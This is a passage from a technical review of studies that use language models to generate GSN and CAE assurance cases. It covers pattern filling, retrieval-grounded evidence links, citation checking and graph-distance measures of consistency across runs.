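The labels are easy to misread because "1 of 3" means choosing one of three options after HasChoice, but creating three branches under one element after HasMultiplicity.

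A pattern for duties like R18 might look like this invented four-line example. It omits the HasPlaceholder lines because the curly brackets already mark the placeholders.

```
Goal(G0, "{Party} {performs the duty}")
Goal(G1.X, "{Condition X} is in place")
SupportedBy(G0, [G1.X], 1)
HasMultiplicity(G0, [G1.X], "1 of *")
```

The star stands for any number. Odu and colleagues ask the model to return the finished case as an indented list, which for R18 could be:

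- **G0**: The processor helps the controller consult the supervisory authority before risky processing.
  - **G1.1**: A contract clause containing the duty is in place. (Undeveloped)
  - **G1.2**: A working procedure is in place. (Undeveloped)

The pattern doesn't fix the number of conditions, so a model could reasonably stop at two or add a third about staff training. If a lawyer has settled on two, the pattern's author should replace the star with a 2. A HasChoice rule would help with evidence by letting G1.2 rest on either the record of a past consultation or, if the processor has none, a rehearsal.

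A model may not follow a pattern given in its prompt. A stricter design would ask the model only for the placeholder values and have an ordinary program build the tree. This would prevent invented element types and duplicate identifiers, but the model could still supply an unreasonable condition.

### Carrying the method over to CAE

The pattern studies described here all used GSN, but most of the predicates translate directly to CAE, which has counterparts for goals, strategies and solutions. The rules for placeholders and repetition need no change.

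However, the R18 pattern above would be incomplete in CAE. GSN lets goals support another goal directly, so the pattern has no strategy and doesn't explain why a clause and a procedure are enough. CAE requires that explanation, written as an argument such as A1 in the original tree. The pattern's author could leave a placeholder for it, but then the model would write the part that most needs a person's judgement.

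Contexts, assumptions and justifications are harder to convert, because the basic form of CAE has no separate elements for them. They make up 10 of the 22 elements in the pattern for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One is the assumption that the developers have identified all relevant threats. The pattern argues over each threat in turn, so the argument fails if the list is incomplete. Whoever converts the pattern could include the assumption in the wording of an argument, where a reviewer may overlook it, or turn it into a claim that needs evidence. The second option is closer to Rushby's advice about missing conditions. CAE also has reusable argument steps of its own, called building blocks, which the reasoning tool Trusta uses.

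### Nine prompts and five systems

Odu and colleagues published their experiments as a preprint in 2024 and in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2025. From 92 studies of patterns, they selected five that contained both a pattern and a case people had derived from it. The five systems were ACAS Xu; BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines; a patient-controlled infusion pump; an instant-messaging server; and a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease from eye scans. The cases are small, with 23 to 27 elements each. Some prompts included the DeepMind pattern and case as a worked example, which left four systems for the main tests.

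The prompts included up to four kinds of knowledge: the pattern and its rules, general information about GSN, information about the system, and the worked example. One prompt included none of these and only asked for a case for the named system. The other eight all included the pattern and covered every combination of the remaining three kinds. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, ran each prompt five times per system, so the eight prompts with added knowledge produced 320 cases.

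The researchers then compared each case with the human-written one, the reference case. Exact match compares the texts character by character and, despite its name, gives partial credit. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words in the generated text also occur in the reference. Cosine similarity turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction:

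cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A perfect score is 1 on all three measures. Odu and colleagues call the cosine score "semantic similarity", but what it measures depends on how the software makes the vectors. If the vectors contain word frequencies, as the very low scores in some rows below suggest, two texts that express the same idea in different words will score poorly.

Without added knowledge, the best median cosine for any system was 0.23. The table gives GPT-4o's medians for the four test systems.

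| System | No added knowledge | Pattern only | All except system information | Pattern and system information | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Messaging server | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

System information mattered most for the infusion pump, where GPT-4o scored 0.81 with all four kinds of knowledge and 0.37 without system information. It hardly mattered for ACAS Xu. General information about GSN added little, probably because the models could already use the notation and the predicates repeat much of that information. GPT-4 Turbo usually scored lower than GPT-4o, and its median on the pump never exceeded 0.59, whichever worked example the prompt contained.

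Odu and colleagues conclude that a worked example helps, but its effect was uneven. When they added one to the pattern and system information, GPT-4o's cosine score rose from 0.83 to 0.92 on BlueROV2 but fell from 0.76 to 0.73 on the pump. The choice of example could also affect exact match much more than cosine score. With the DeepMind example and all the other knowledge, GPT-4o's exact match on BlueROV2 was 0.65. With any other example it was about 0.2, yet the cosine score stayed between 0.86 and 0.89, presumably because the cases used much the same words in a different order or layout.

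### Faults found by hand

Odu and colleagues found that most of the cases the models wrote without a pattern had no clear hierarchy. Some elements had no identifier. GPT-4 Turbo once used "S" for both strategies and solutions, and GPT-4o used six different abbreviations for solutions in a single case. The models also invented element types, including "Inference". They used "Argument" and "Evidence" as well, which are CAE terms rather than GSN terms, so they may have been mixing the two notations.

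When the models were given a pattern, the main problem was repetition. They sometimes wrote the same goal several times with the same identifier, and occasionally left pattern markings in the finished case. They also misread cardinality, the number of times a branch should occur. The BlueROV2 pattern asks for one or more instances of a certain goal. The reference case has three instances, develops only one of them, and contains 24 elements. Given the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one instance in a case of 18 elements, while GPT-4o wrote three and developed them all in a case of 42 elements. Both cases satisfy "one or more". Whether GPT-4o's extra branches are useful or padding depends on the vehicle's hazards, which can't be determined by counting elements.

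Odu and colleagues suggest that complex patterns with many placeholders may explain the weaker results on the pump and the messaging server. This is plausible for the pump, whose pattern has 21 placeholders, but the server's pattern has only nine, one fewer than the pattern for ACAS Xu. For the server, a better explanation is probably that the model had to add more. The server's pattern has 15 elements and its reference case has 24, while the ACAS Xu pattern has 22 and its reference case has 24.

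Two of the researchers also rated 40 cases for reasonableness, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). The cases came from the prompt with the pattern, system information and worked example, which had scored best overall. GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, both close to "moderately reasonable". GPT-4o's cases for the infusion pump averaged 3.8 from one rater and 3.2 from the other, although their median cosine similarity was 0.73.

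### How much of the similarity is copying

A model can score well on these measures by repeating its prompt. The prompt contains the pattern's wording, and much of the reference case shares that wording because people wrote the case from the same pattern. In the R18 example, the words "is in place" would appear in every finished case, even if the model chose the conditions badly.

The overlap is especially close for ACAS Xu. The published case covered only part of the pattern, so Odu and colleagues completed it with a simple text substitution, replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu". The pattern also has no rules for choice or multiplicity and no evidence elements. GPT-4o's score of 0.92 therefore does little to show that it can choose evidence or judge how many branches an argument needs.

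The system information came from the same papers as the reference cases, so even if the researchers left the cases out of the prompt, the extracts probably contained some of the same phrases. This may account for part of the large improvement on the infusion pump. The improvement still has some value, since a human author would also need facts about the pump, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from finding the right facts and how much from repeating the right phrases.

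The models may also have seen the papers in training. Odu and colleagues hoped that the unfamiliar predicate format would reduce this problem, but it would not stop a model from recalling the finished case. The low scores without added knowledge are more reassuring, because models that had memorised the cases should have scored above 0.23 when given a system's name.

A useful control would be to fill in the obvious placeholders by hand, without a model, and score the result. A test of a related tool gives a rough idea of what this might show. In *SmartGSN*, Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues (2024) present an online tool that fills patterns with GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, converts the text into GSN diagrams and lets users edit them. They tested whether the tool could detect the pattern behind each of the same five human-written cases, but did not test pattern filling again. The tool reports a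 match if either BLEU or cosine similarity between the pattern and the case reaches a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.4, SmartGSN found all the patterns behind the cases except one of the two behind BlueROV2. At 0.6 it missed the patterns for the pump and the DeepMind system, and at 0.8 it found none. The unfilled ACAS Xu pattern therefore scored at least 0.6 against the finished case on one of the measures. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the pattern and the case were both in predicate form and shared words such as "SupportedBy". Odu and colleagues describe no trials with a pattern that the case did not follow, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

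Other researchers could run the proper control, because Odu's (2024) master's thesis, also called *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, reproduces the patterns and reference cases for all five systems.

### GPT-4 without patterns

Research on this subject began with free generation. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) report what they believed was the first study of safety cases written by GPT-4. They first put 19 questions about GSN to the model. Two graduate students gave the answers an average rating of 1.44 on a scale from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate). GPT-4 then wrote 32 safety cases, half for an X-ray machine and half for software that recognises road conditions from tyre noise. The prompts varied in whether they described the system and whether they gave the rules of GSN.

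The average cosine similarity was 0.87 for the X-ray machine and 0.89 for the tyre software, far above the 0.23 that Odu and colleagues later reported for free generation. Scores from the two studies should not be ranked together, because Sivakumar and colleagues made their vectors with BERT, a Google language model, and such vectors are often close together even for loosely related texts. The higher scores therefore don't show that the older model wrote better cases. Three raters who compared the same cases with the references gave averages of 3.38 and 3.0 on a scale where 1 is totally correct and 3 is moderately correct.

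The study also shows an advantage of working without a pattern. In one such run, GPT-4's case for the X-ray machine included a branch on compliance with safety standards that the human-written case lacked. Sivakumar and colleagues considered this a reasonable addition. The branch's evidence included compliance certificates, but the researchers judged only whether the branch made sense and did not check that such certificates existed.

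### Two studies of driverless vehicles

Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025), applied the predicate method to the part of an open-source driving system that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move. They wrote a safety case by hand with AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components that provides an argument pattern for each stage of the work. Their case combined three of these patterns and had 38 elements, including 15 goals and 5 solutions. They then had GPT-4o try to recreate the case, five times with all four kinds of knowledge and five times with none. The median cosine similarity was 0.81 with the knowledge and 0.22 without.

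The two prompts differed in everything, not just the pattern, so the result doesn't show how much the pattern contributed. Copying is also a more direct concern than in the earlier experiments, because the system information included material that the researchers had produced while writing the reference case. Some of that material is doubtful. For example, one requirement limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to 0.001 metres, which is unrealistic for moving traffic. A model could have increased its similarity to the reference case by repeating this figure. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed the reference case.

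A model can also learn the form of a case through fine-tuning, or further training, instead of from a prompt. *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments* (Zambou Zambou, 2025), a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), defines a tag for each GSN element in XML, a text format for nested data. ChatGPT supplied the names of 1,000 safety-critical systems, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, wrote a safety analysis and a safety case for each. Zambou Zambou then fine-tuned the much smaller Llama 3 8B on these examples, none of which were records of real engineering. The complete XML template in the thesis gives two different solutions the identifier E2, a mistake that a short program could catch.

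Zambou Zambou tested the trained model on three subsystems of U-SHIFT, a driverless vehicle with interchangeable capsules, and checked each case for five things. All three cases passed the checks on the main goal, context, subsystems and hazards. The fifth check was whether the case named the safety standards listed in the input. One case partly passed and two failed.

Some of the passes look generous. The case for the communication system had to cover four subsystems and five hazards, but the thesis lists only three goals for the subsystems and three for the hazards. Unless some goals covered more than one item, the case left something out. The thesis also doesn't compare the trained model with the untrained Llama model, so the benefit of the training is unclear.

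### Choosing between a pattern and free generation

None of these studies compares the two approaches on equal terms. In the main experiments by Odu and colleagues, every prompt that included information about the system also included the pattern. A fair test would give a model the same system information with and without a pattern, and have people judge the results without knowing which ones used the pattern.

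Even so, the faults found by hand suggest where each approach is useful. A pattern suits families of similar requirements, such as a processor's duties under the GDPR. It makes the finished cases easier to compare and gives the model fewer chances to break the notation's rules. But someone has to choose a suitable pattern, and a model may fill in an unsuitable one without any warning. For example, a processor must not hire another processor without the controller's authorisation, and a clause and a procedure would not establish that it had never hired one without authorisation.

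Cases generated from a pattern also share its gaps. The R18 tree did not account for requests that go to a mailbox nobody reads, and 20 cases from the same pattern would probably all miss this problem.

Free generation is more useful for a new kind of system or law, for which no pattern exists, and for finding claims that a pattern's author overlooked. Its results need more checking for form and relevance. A developer could combine the approaches by having a model fill the pattern and then, in a separate call without the pattern, list ways the duty might still go unmet. If the model mentioned the unread mailbox, the developer could add to the pattern a condition about receiving requests.

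## Tying the evidence to real documents

A model working from the law alone can only name the evidence that should exist, and an argument pattern adds structure but no facts. The model needs access to the company's documents to link E1 to an actual contract.

### Searching before writing

The usual way to provide this access is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits the documents into passages, called chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings usually have vectors that lie close together. The program converts the search query in the same way and returns the nearest chunks. One measure of nearness is the L2 distance between a query q and a chunk c:

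d(q, c) = √((q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + … + (qₙ − cₙ)²)

The language model then receives these chunks together with the requirement, and writes its answer from them.

For R18, a search for "help with prior consultation" would probably find the contract clause, but it could easily miss the procedure if the company calls it "High-risk project checklist". A model limited to a single search can't try again. In agentic RAG, the model chooses its own searches and reads the results before deciding whether to search again or start writing. If the clause names the checklist, the model can search for that name next.

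### The PATROLIoT system

Ikhwantri and colleagues built an agentic system for PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitor made by the Cypriot firm Catalink. PATROLIoT has environmental sensors and a camera for rural areas, and it sends an alert when its software detects smoke or fire. Because it transmits data to a backend, it falls under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It isn't one of the "important" or "critical" products that the Act lists, so Catalink does the assessment itself. Under Annex VIII, the manufacturer of such a product prepares the technical documentation and declares "on its sole responsibility" that the product meets the requirements. An outside assessor may therefore never open the test reports that the case cites.

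The Act is in force, but most of it does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives 11 December 2027 as the date of full application. The rules on notifying conformity assessment bodies, which assess products when self-assessment is not enough, have applied since 11 June 2026. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that manufacturers' reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026.

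Ikhwantri and colleagues converted Catalink's documents to text and split the text into chunks of 3,000 characters. Each chunk repeats the last 500 characters of the one before, which makes a split less likely to separate a sentence from the words that explain it. They then used an embedding model called BGE-M3 to turn the chunks into vectors for a searchable database.

The agent starts with one requirement and a product description of less than 1,800 characters, which covers details such as the operating system, communication protocols and security features. It can search by meaning, require a particular keyword, or search only files whose names match a pattern. Another tool lists the file names in advance. The file-name search selects the matching files before looking for chunks inside them, because taking the ten nearest chunks from the whole collection and then discarding those from other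 files might leave none.

When the agent decides it has enough material, it writes a CAE tree. Each evidence element has a type, a confidence score, a description, and provenance metadata that records where the evidence came from. The prompt instructs the agent to base the case on evidence, to be explicit about gaps, and to get the user's confirmation before saving anything.

Ikhwantri and colleagues ran the whole system locally, so none of Catalink's documents went to an outside AI service. This limited them to a model they could run themselves, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The results are also hard to check because the generation code, the finished cases and Catalink's documents are confidential.

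### What citation coverage measures

The 70 PATROLIoT cases cover seven requirements of the Act. Ikhwantri and colleagues measured their grounding by citation coverage:

citation coverage = evidence elements with a document link / all evidence elements = 307 / 356 ≈ 86.2%

This is about 4.4 links per case. The paper gives no coverage figure for a system that searches only once, so it is unknown how much the repeated searches contribute.

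The 307 links came from only 42 source entries, so each entry appears about seven times on average. Some reuse is sensible. *CYBERFORT* (2026) describes a compliance platform for small firms that stores the report from a penetration test (a simulated attack) as one item and links it to requirements in several laws and standards. The same documents should also recur because there are about ten cases per requirement. But the average of 4.4 links per case may represent far fewer than 4.4 different documents.

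Only 22 of the 42 entries had a formal file extension, such as ".pdf". The other 20 could be real documents cited by title, labels too vague to trace, or fabrications. Ikhwantri and colleagues attribute the variation to inconsistent metadata in a small firm's files, which is plausible, but they don't report how many entries led to a file someone could open.

Coverage is also easy to raise without improving a case. Deleting the 49 unlinked elements, or attaching an arbitrary file name to each, would bring it to 100%. A claim with no evidence elements doesn't enter the calculation. A link made in good faith counts in full even if the document is out of date, doesn't contain the stated evidence, or is too weak to support the claim.

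Work on other retrieval systems suggests that models can often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Citations from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, passed these checks 100%, 94% and 48% of the time, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the last check, at 77%.

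These figures may be somewhat harsh. When several sentences precede a citation, Onweller and colleagues' parser applies the citation to all of them, and a fact fails if the judge model's verdict is uncertain. Their study excludes systems that cite a company's internal documents.

The results on longer searches are more worrying for agentic systems. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant, so citation coverage would not have revealed the decline. Ikhwantri and colleagues don't report how many searches their agent made.

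Similar problems occur with legal documents. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 532 questions from Canadian court decisions, and 20–29% of the models' claims lacked support in the documents. Even when the search covered only the decisions that experts had used, at least 20% of claims were unsupported. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of the unsupported claims by hand. About half were hallucinations, including some that confused "shall not" with "may not". The rest were mostly reasonable statements that the automatic check had failed to match to the text. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the true hallucination rate is between 8% and 29%.

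### Checking a link

A developer can find many of these faults by running four further checks on each link. The first is to resolve the link by opening the file it refers to. This takes little effort and would catch the invented consultation record in E3. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses in its tests were fabricated. A private collection allows a stricter rule. In Moghaddam's proposed design, each retrieved passage has a permanent identifier, and the model must cite identifiers from its search results. If a program enforces this rule, the model can still cite the wrong passage, but not one that doesn't exist.

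The next step is to find the passage. For this, the evidence element should contain an exact quotation and its location, as in this invented record for E1:

```json
{
  "id": "E1",
  "text": "Contract clause",
  "source": {
    "file": "processing_agreement_client07_v3.pdf",
    "location": "clause 9.4",
    "quote": "The processor shall assist the controller with prior consultation",
    "version": "3",
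    "effective_date": "2026-03-02"
  }
}
```

An ordinary program can search the file for the quoted words. Quoting also seems safer than summarizing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from single documents had errors, compared with 71% of the sampled sentences in the notes that combined several sources. When the researchers gave the final writer the snippets instead of the notes, the share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors were about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

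Someone must then compare the passage with the evidence element and the claim. A real quotation can still be irrelevant, partly because models may write from memory and select supporting passages afterwards, a process that *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) describes. Inference models can do some of the comparison, but a person will have to settle the doubtful cases, which can be slow. Zhao and colleagues' legal experts needed over an hour per question, on average, to judge the documents that the competing search methods had returned.

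The last check is on the cited document's date and version. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal AI systems that use retrieval now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas earlier systems invented documents. Under Article 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must write the technical documentation before the product goes on sale and keep it up to date where appropriate, at least during the support period. These updates mean that a link that was correct at launch may be wrong a year later.

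A hash can help here. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. The tool in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) stores hashes of training data and model files as part of the evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. For E1, a matching hash would show that the contract is the same file the reviewer read, but the parties could still have signed a newer one.

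Applied to the R18 tree, the checks look like this:

| Check | E1: contract clause | E2: procedure | E3: consultation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve the link | The contract with this controller opens | The procedure file opens | The cited file number leads to a record |
| Find the passage | The quoted clause is in it | It contains steps for handling a controller's request | It names the controller and the supervisory authority |
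| Compare the text | The clause covers prior consultation | The steps cover requests made before processing starts | The processor actually helped, and did so before processing started |
| Check date and version | The contract is in force and no amendment removes the clause | The version is approved and current | The record is unaltered and describes work under the current procedure |

E1 is hard because a processor with twenty controllers probably has twenty nearly identical contracts, and the search may return the right clause from the wrong one. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a collection of 362 documents. For questions about non-disclosure agreements, over 95% of the chunks that a standard system retrieved came from the wrong document. Adding a summary of the source document, about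 150 characters long, to the front of every chunk reduced the error. The agent's file-name filter could also help if the file names identify the customers.

A procedure should be the latest version, but E3 is a consultation record and should stay as it was first written, so a recent edit would be a reason for suspicion. Even if all three items pass every check, a reviewer still has to decide whether one consultation is enough to show that the procedure works.

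### What a missing link means

Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the 49 evidence elements without links as a useful sign of documentation gaps. A firm could review them before an audit and write any missing documentation. This is sensible, but links can be missing for other reasons.

A search may miss a document that exists, perhaps because nobody added it to the collection or because it uses different words from the query. Technical files are especially hard to search. *GEMS-RAG* (2026) explains that the meaning of a passage in an engineering standard often depends on tables, figures and related sections, so a system that retrieves separate pieces of text can return something relevant but incomplete. A stronger writing model would not make up for text that the search fails to return. *StrucChunk* (2026) makes this point about legal provisions, and it applies even more to a firm's private files,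 which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

Alternatively, the agent may have found the document but failed to record the link, or asked for evidence the case doesn't need, such as a consultation record from a processor whose customers have never had to consult the authority.

A model can also attach a link where the firm has a gap, because a basic vector search returns the nearest chunks even when none of them is relevant. Some of the 307 linked elements may therefore be gaps, just as some of the 49 unlinked ones may be false alarms.

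Ikhwantri and colleagues probably have the data to tell some of these cases apart. If nine of the ten runs for a requirement link to a test report, the missing link in the tenth is more likely a failure of that run. They also tested inference models on an independent auditor's records for PATROLIoT, which list gaps in the evidence. Comparing those gaps with the 49 missing links would show how often the two agree, but they don't report this comparison.

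A firm can test its own search more directly by choosing documents it knows it has and counting how many the agent finds. If the agent misses three out of ten, the firm should hesitate to conclude from a missing link that the document doesn't exist. Until someone who knows the files has checked them, the evidence element should read "not found" and list the searches the agent tried.

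## Comparing repeated generations by counts and graph distance

A developer without a human-written case for comparison can run the generator several times and compare the results. If four runs for R18 base the duty on a contract clause and a procedure, and a fifth adds staff training as a third condition, the developer knows that whether the third condition appears depends partly on chance.

In their 2025 study, Ikhwantri and Marijan separate two kinds of comparison. Within-model comparison sets several runs of one model side by side, much as a researcher might ask the same person to label a text twice. Between-model comparison does the same with cases from different models. Five runs of one model give ten pairs of cases for each requirement, and two models with five runs each give 25 pairs between them. For n runs that produce the trees G₁ to Gₙ, the mean within-model distance is

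D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(Gᵢ, Gⱼ), summed over every pair with i < j

where d is any measure of how far apart two cases are. Ikhwantri and Marijan use two such measures, one based on counts and one on shape.

### The flat metric and graph edit distance

The flat metric is the absolute difference in the number of elements of one type. If n_t(A) is the number of elements of type t in case A, then

F_t(A, B) = |n_t(A) − n_t(B)|

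A developer calculates the flat metric separately for main claims, sub-claims, arguments and evidence, ignoring their wording and the links between them. The type names must match across runs, and the cases that Odu and colleagues generated without a pattern show that they may not. If one run labels three documents as solutions and another labels the same three as evidence, the metric gives a difference of three for each type.

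Graph edit distance is the smallest number of node and edge changes that turns one graph into another. More generally, each change can have its own cost. Limmer and Kriege (2026), in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*, define the distance as the cost of the cheapest sequence of edits:

GED(G₁, G₂) = min C(γ), over all edit sequences γ that turn G₁ into G₂

The permitted edits are adding, deleting and relabelling nodes or edges. A distance of zero means the two graphs have the same shape and, if the calculation includes labels, the same labels in the same places.

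### Two runs for R18

The original R18 tree has two sub-claims. The contract clause E1 supports C1, while the procedure document E2 and the consultation record E3 both support C2. Suppose that a second run produces this tree:

- **C0**, main claim: the processor helps the controller consult the supervisory authority before risky processing.
  - **A1**, argument: the processor has accepted the duty, is able to carry it out, and has done so before.
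    - **C1**, sub-claim: the contract contains the duty.
      - **E1**, evidence: the contract clause.
    - **C2**, sub-claim: a working procedure exists.
      - **E2**, evidence: the procedure document.
    - **C3**, sub-claim: the processor has helped a controller in this way.
      - **E3**, evidence: the record of a past consultation.

The flat metric gives a difference of one for sub-claims and zero for everything else, including evidence. For the edit distance, let the label of each node be its type only, and let every edit cost 1. Four edits turn the first tree into the second:

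1. Add the sub-claim C3.
2. Add a link between A1 and C3.
3. Delete the link between C2 and E3.
4. Add a link between C3 and E3.

No shorter sequence exists. The first tree has a claim with two evidence elements and the second tree has no such claim, so the sequence must remove at least one link. The second tree also has one more link overall, so the sequence must add at least two. Adding the new sub-claim brings the minimum to four edits.

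The edit distance therefore includes the move of E3, which the flat metric does not count. The move affects the argument because E3 now supports a claim about what the processor did rather than one about its procedure.

Now suppose that C1 in the second tree reads "The contract does not contain the duty". This reverses the claim and ruins the case, but the counts are the same and the distance is still 4. Similarly, in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of the content in 75 JSON files, to ten different degrees each, and compared the 750 altered files with the originals. A standard tree edit distance gave every pair a perfect similarity of 1.0.

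### The EXCLAIM values

Ikhwantri and Marijan applied both measures to their generated GDPR cases. The table gives the mean differences in counts.

| Element type | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sub-claim | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Argument, labelled "ArgumentClaim" | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Argument, labelled "ArgumentSubClaim" | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Evidence | 0.89 | 2.90 |

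The two argument types are presumably arguments beneath the main claim and arguments beneath a sub-claim.

Invented examples show what these averages mean. If four runs have two sub-claims and the fifth has three, four of the ten pairs of runs differ by one, so the mean difference is 0.4. If this happened for one requirement in five and the counts never varied for the rest, the average would be 0.08. For evidence, five runs with 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 elements have a mean difference of 1.0, slightly more than the published 0.89.

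Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that someone checking a case's validity can concentrate on the coverage of evidence instead of the arguments and sub-claims. They are probably right that the amount of evidence is less stable. The within-model difference for evidence is about eleven times that for sub-claims. A case usually has more evidence elements than sub-claims, so their counts have more room to differ, but this would explain the whole gap only if cases had about eleven evidence elements for every sub-claim, which seems unlikely.

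Two runs can each have two sub-claims but agree on only one, as when one run pairs the contract with a procedure and the other pairs it with staff training. The flat metric still gives zero in both directions, so it doesn't show that the sub-claims need less checking. The zero for main claims is even less informative, because the format provides for exactly one main claim per case, so all five runs could leave out the word "before" and still score 0.00.

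The models had no company documents, so an extra evidence element is only one more suggestion about what to collect, and a longer list may do no harm. A wrong sub-claim is more serious at this stage because the company will look for evidence of the wrong thing.

The lowest structural edit distance between models was 3.26, between phi-4 and GPT-4o. That is slightly less than the distance between the two R18 trees if Ikhwantri and Marijan also counted every edit as 1, but they do not say how they weighted edits. Interpreting the figure also requires the distance between runs of the same model. If phi-4's own runs were typically three edits apart, a distance of 3.26 from GPT-4o would indicate almost no difference between the models beyond that variation.

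### Agreement from a template

High agreement between repeated generations may come from the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave six models the required schema and ran each of 75 tasks ten times at each of nine temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses each token). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) averaged a consistency score of 0.999 for structure and 0.495 for content. The structure hardly varied because the schema had largely fixed it. An assurance-case prompt that asks for "two to four sub-claims, each with one item of evidence" would similarly raise agreement on the flat metric.

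The 0.495 does not mean that half the content changed. Wang and colleagues calculate their score from σ̂, the standard deviation of the similarities between runs, as a share of the largest value it could have:

score = (1 / (1 + 2σ̂))²⁰

For a single set of runs, a score of 0.495 corresponds to a σ̂ of only about 0.018. The formula also depends on the spread of the similarities, not their level, so ten outputs that were all equally unlike one another would have no spread and score a perfect 1. For assurance cases, the mean distance D is easier to interpret.

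Temperature also matters. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's content score fell from 0.565 to 0.414, while its structure score fell only from 1.000 to 0.988. Ikhwantri and Marijan do not report a temperature for EXCLAIM, so readers can't tell how much a lower setting would have reduced the differences between cases from the same model. Lowering the temperature would make the cases more similar but would not improve them.

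A model may also tend to use the same template. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained classifiers to tell GPT-4o's cases from human-written ones, and the best were right about 97% of the time. However, a program that always answered "generated" would have been right 85% of the time, since 61 of the 72 test cases were generated. The classifiers also seem to have relied more on the elements than on the links, which GPT-4o had added separately. Still, the result fits the idea that GPT-4o tends to build cases in a recognisable way, and a model that always uses the same template will produce similar cases each time, whether or not the template suits the requirement.

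No study of assurance cases directly measures how closely agreement tracks quality, but Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, investigated a related task. They had three models answer questions from six datasets, including school arithmetic and medical exams, with 20 attempts per question. They turned the reasoning in each attempt into a graph and measured how far apart the graphs were. They also estimated faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning supported the answer. Greater disagreement went with lower faithfulness in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but the correlation was stronger than −0.3 in only two of them, so disagreement was a weak warning sign. Agreement could also mislead. When they replaced most of the attempts with near-copies of a single one, the agreement score rose sharply, and it would do so even if the copied reasoning were wrong.

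### What repair does to the figures

GPT-4o repaired the malformed files before Ikhwantri and Marijan compared the EXCLAIM cases, so some of the measured agreement may come from GPT-4o's repairs. They single out phi-4, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B for consistent structure. Phi-4 needed few repairs, so its consistency comes mostly from its own output. But Gemma 2 9B probably had only ten valid files before the repair, and Gemma 2 27B had none.

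If Gemma's drafts were complete trees with a stray comma, GPT-4o may have copied their structure, but if they were loose prose, it had to choose the structure itself. In the between-model comparison, the cases closest to GPT-4o's own were phi-4's, which GPT-4o had barely changed. If GPT-4o had rebuilt Gemma's cases in its own style, those should have been the closest. GPT-4o therefore probably kept much of Gemma's structure, although it may repair cases in a different style from the one it writes in.

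Discarding files can also distort the figures. If Ikhwantri and Marijan dropped the files that still lacked sub-claims or evidence after the repair, they removed the most unusual runs, and the remaining ones would look more alike. Wang and colleagues' score is an extreme case because it is set to 1 whenever there is only one output. If a developer dropped nine failed runs out of ten before scoring, the model would appear perfectly consistent.

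A developer can avoid most of this by publishing the share of valid files next to the agreement figures, and by calculating agreement separately for files that needed no repair. To estimate the repairer's influence, the developer could send it the same malformed file five times and count the elements it adds. A simpler option is to repair the files with an ordinary program, as Ikhwantri and colleagues did for the wildfire monitor. Such a program returns the same output for the same input, so it adds no variation, and it doesn't bias the cases toward a particular style of argument. Ikhwantri and colleagues' cases, about ten per requirement, would suit a repeatability study well.

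### Calculating the distance

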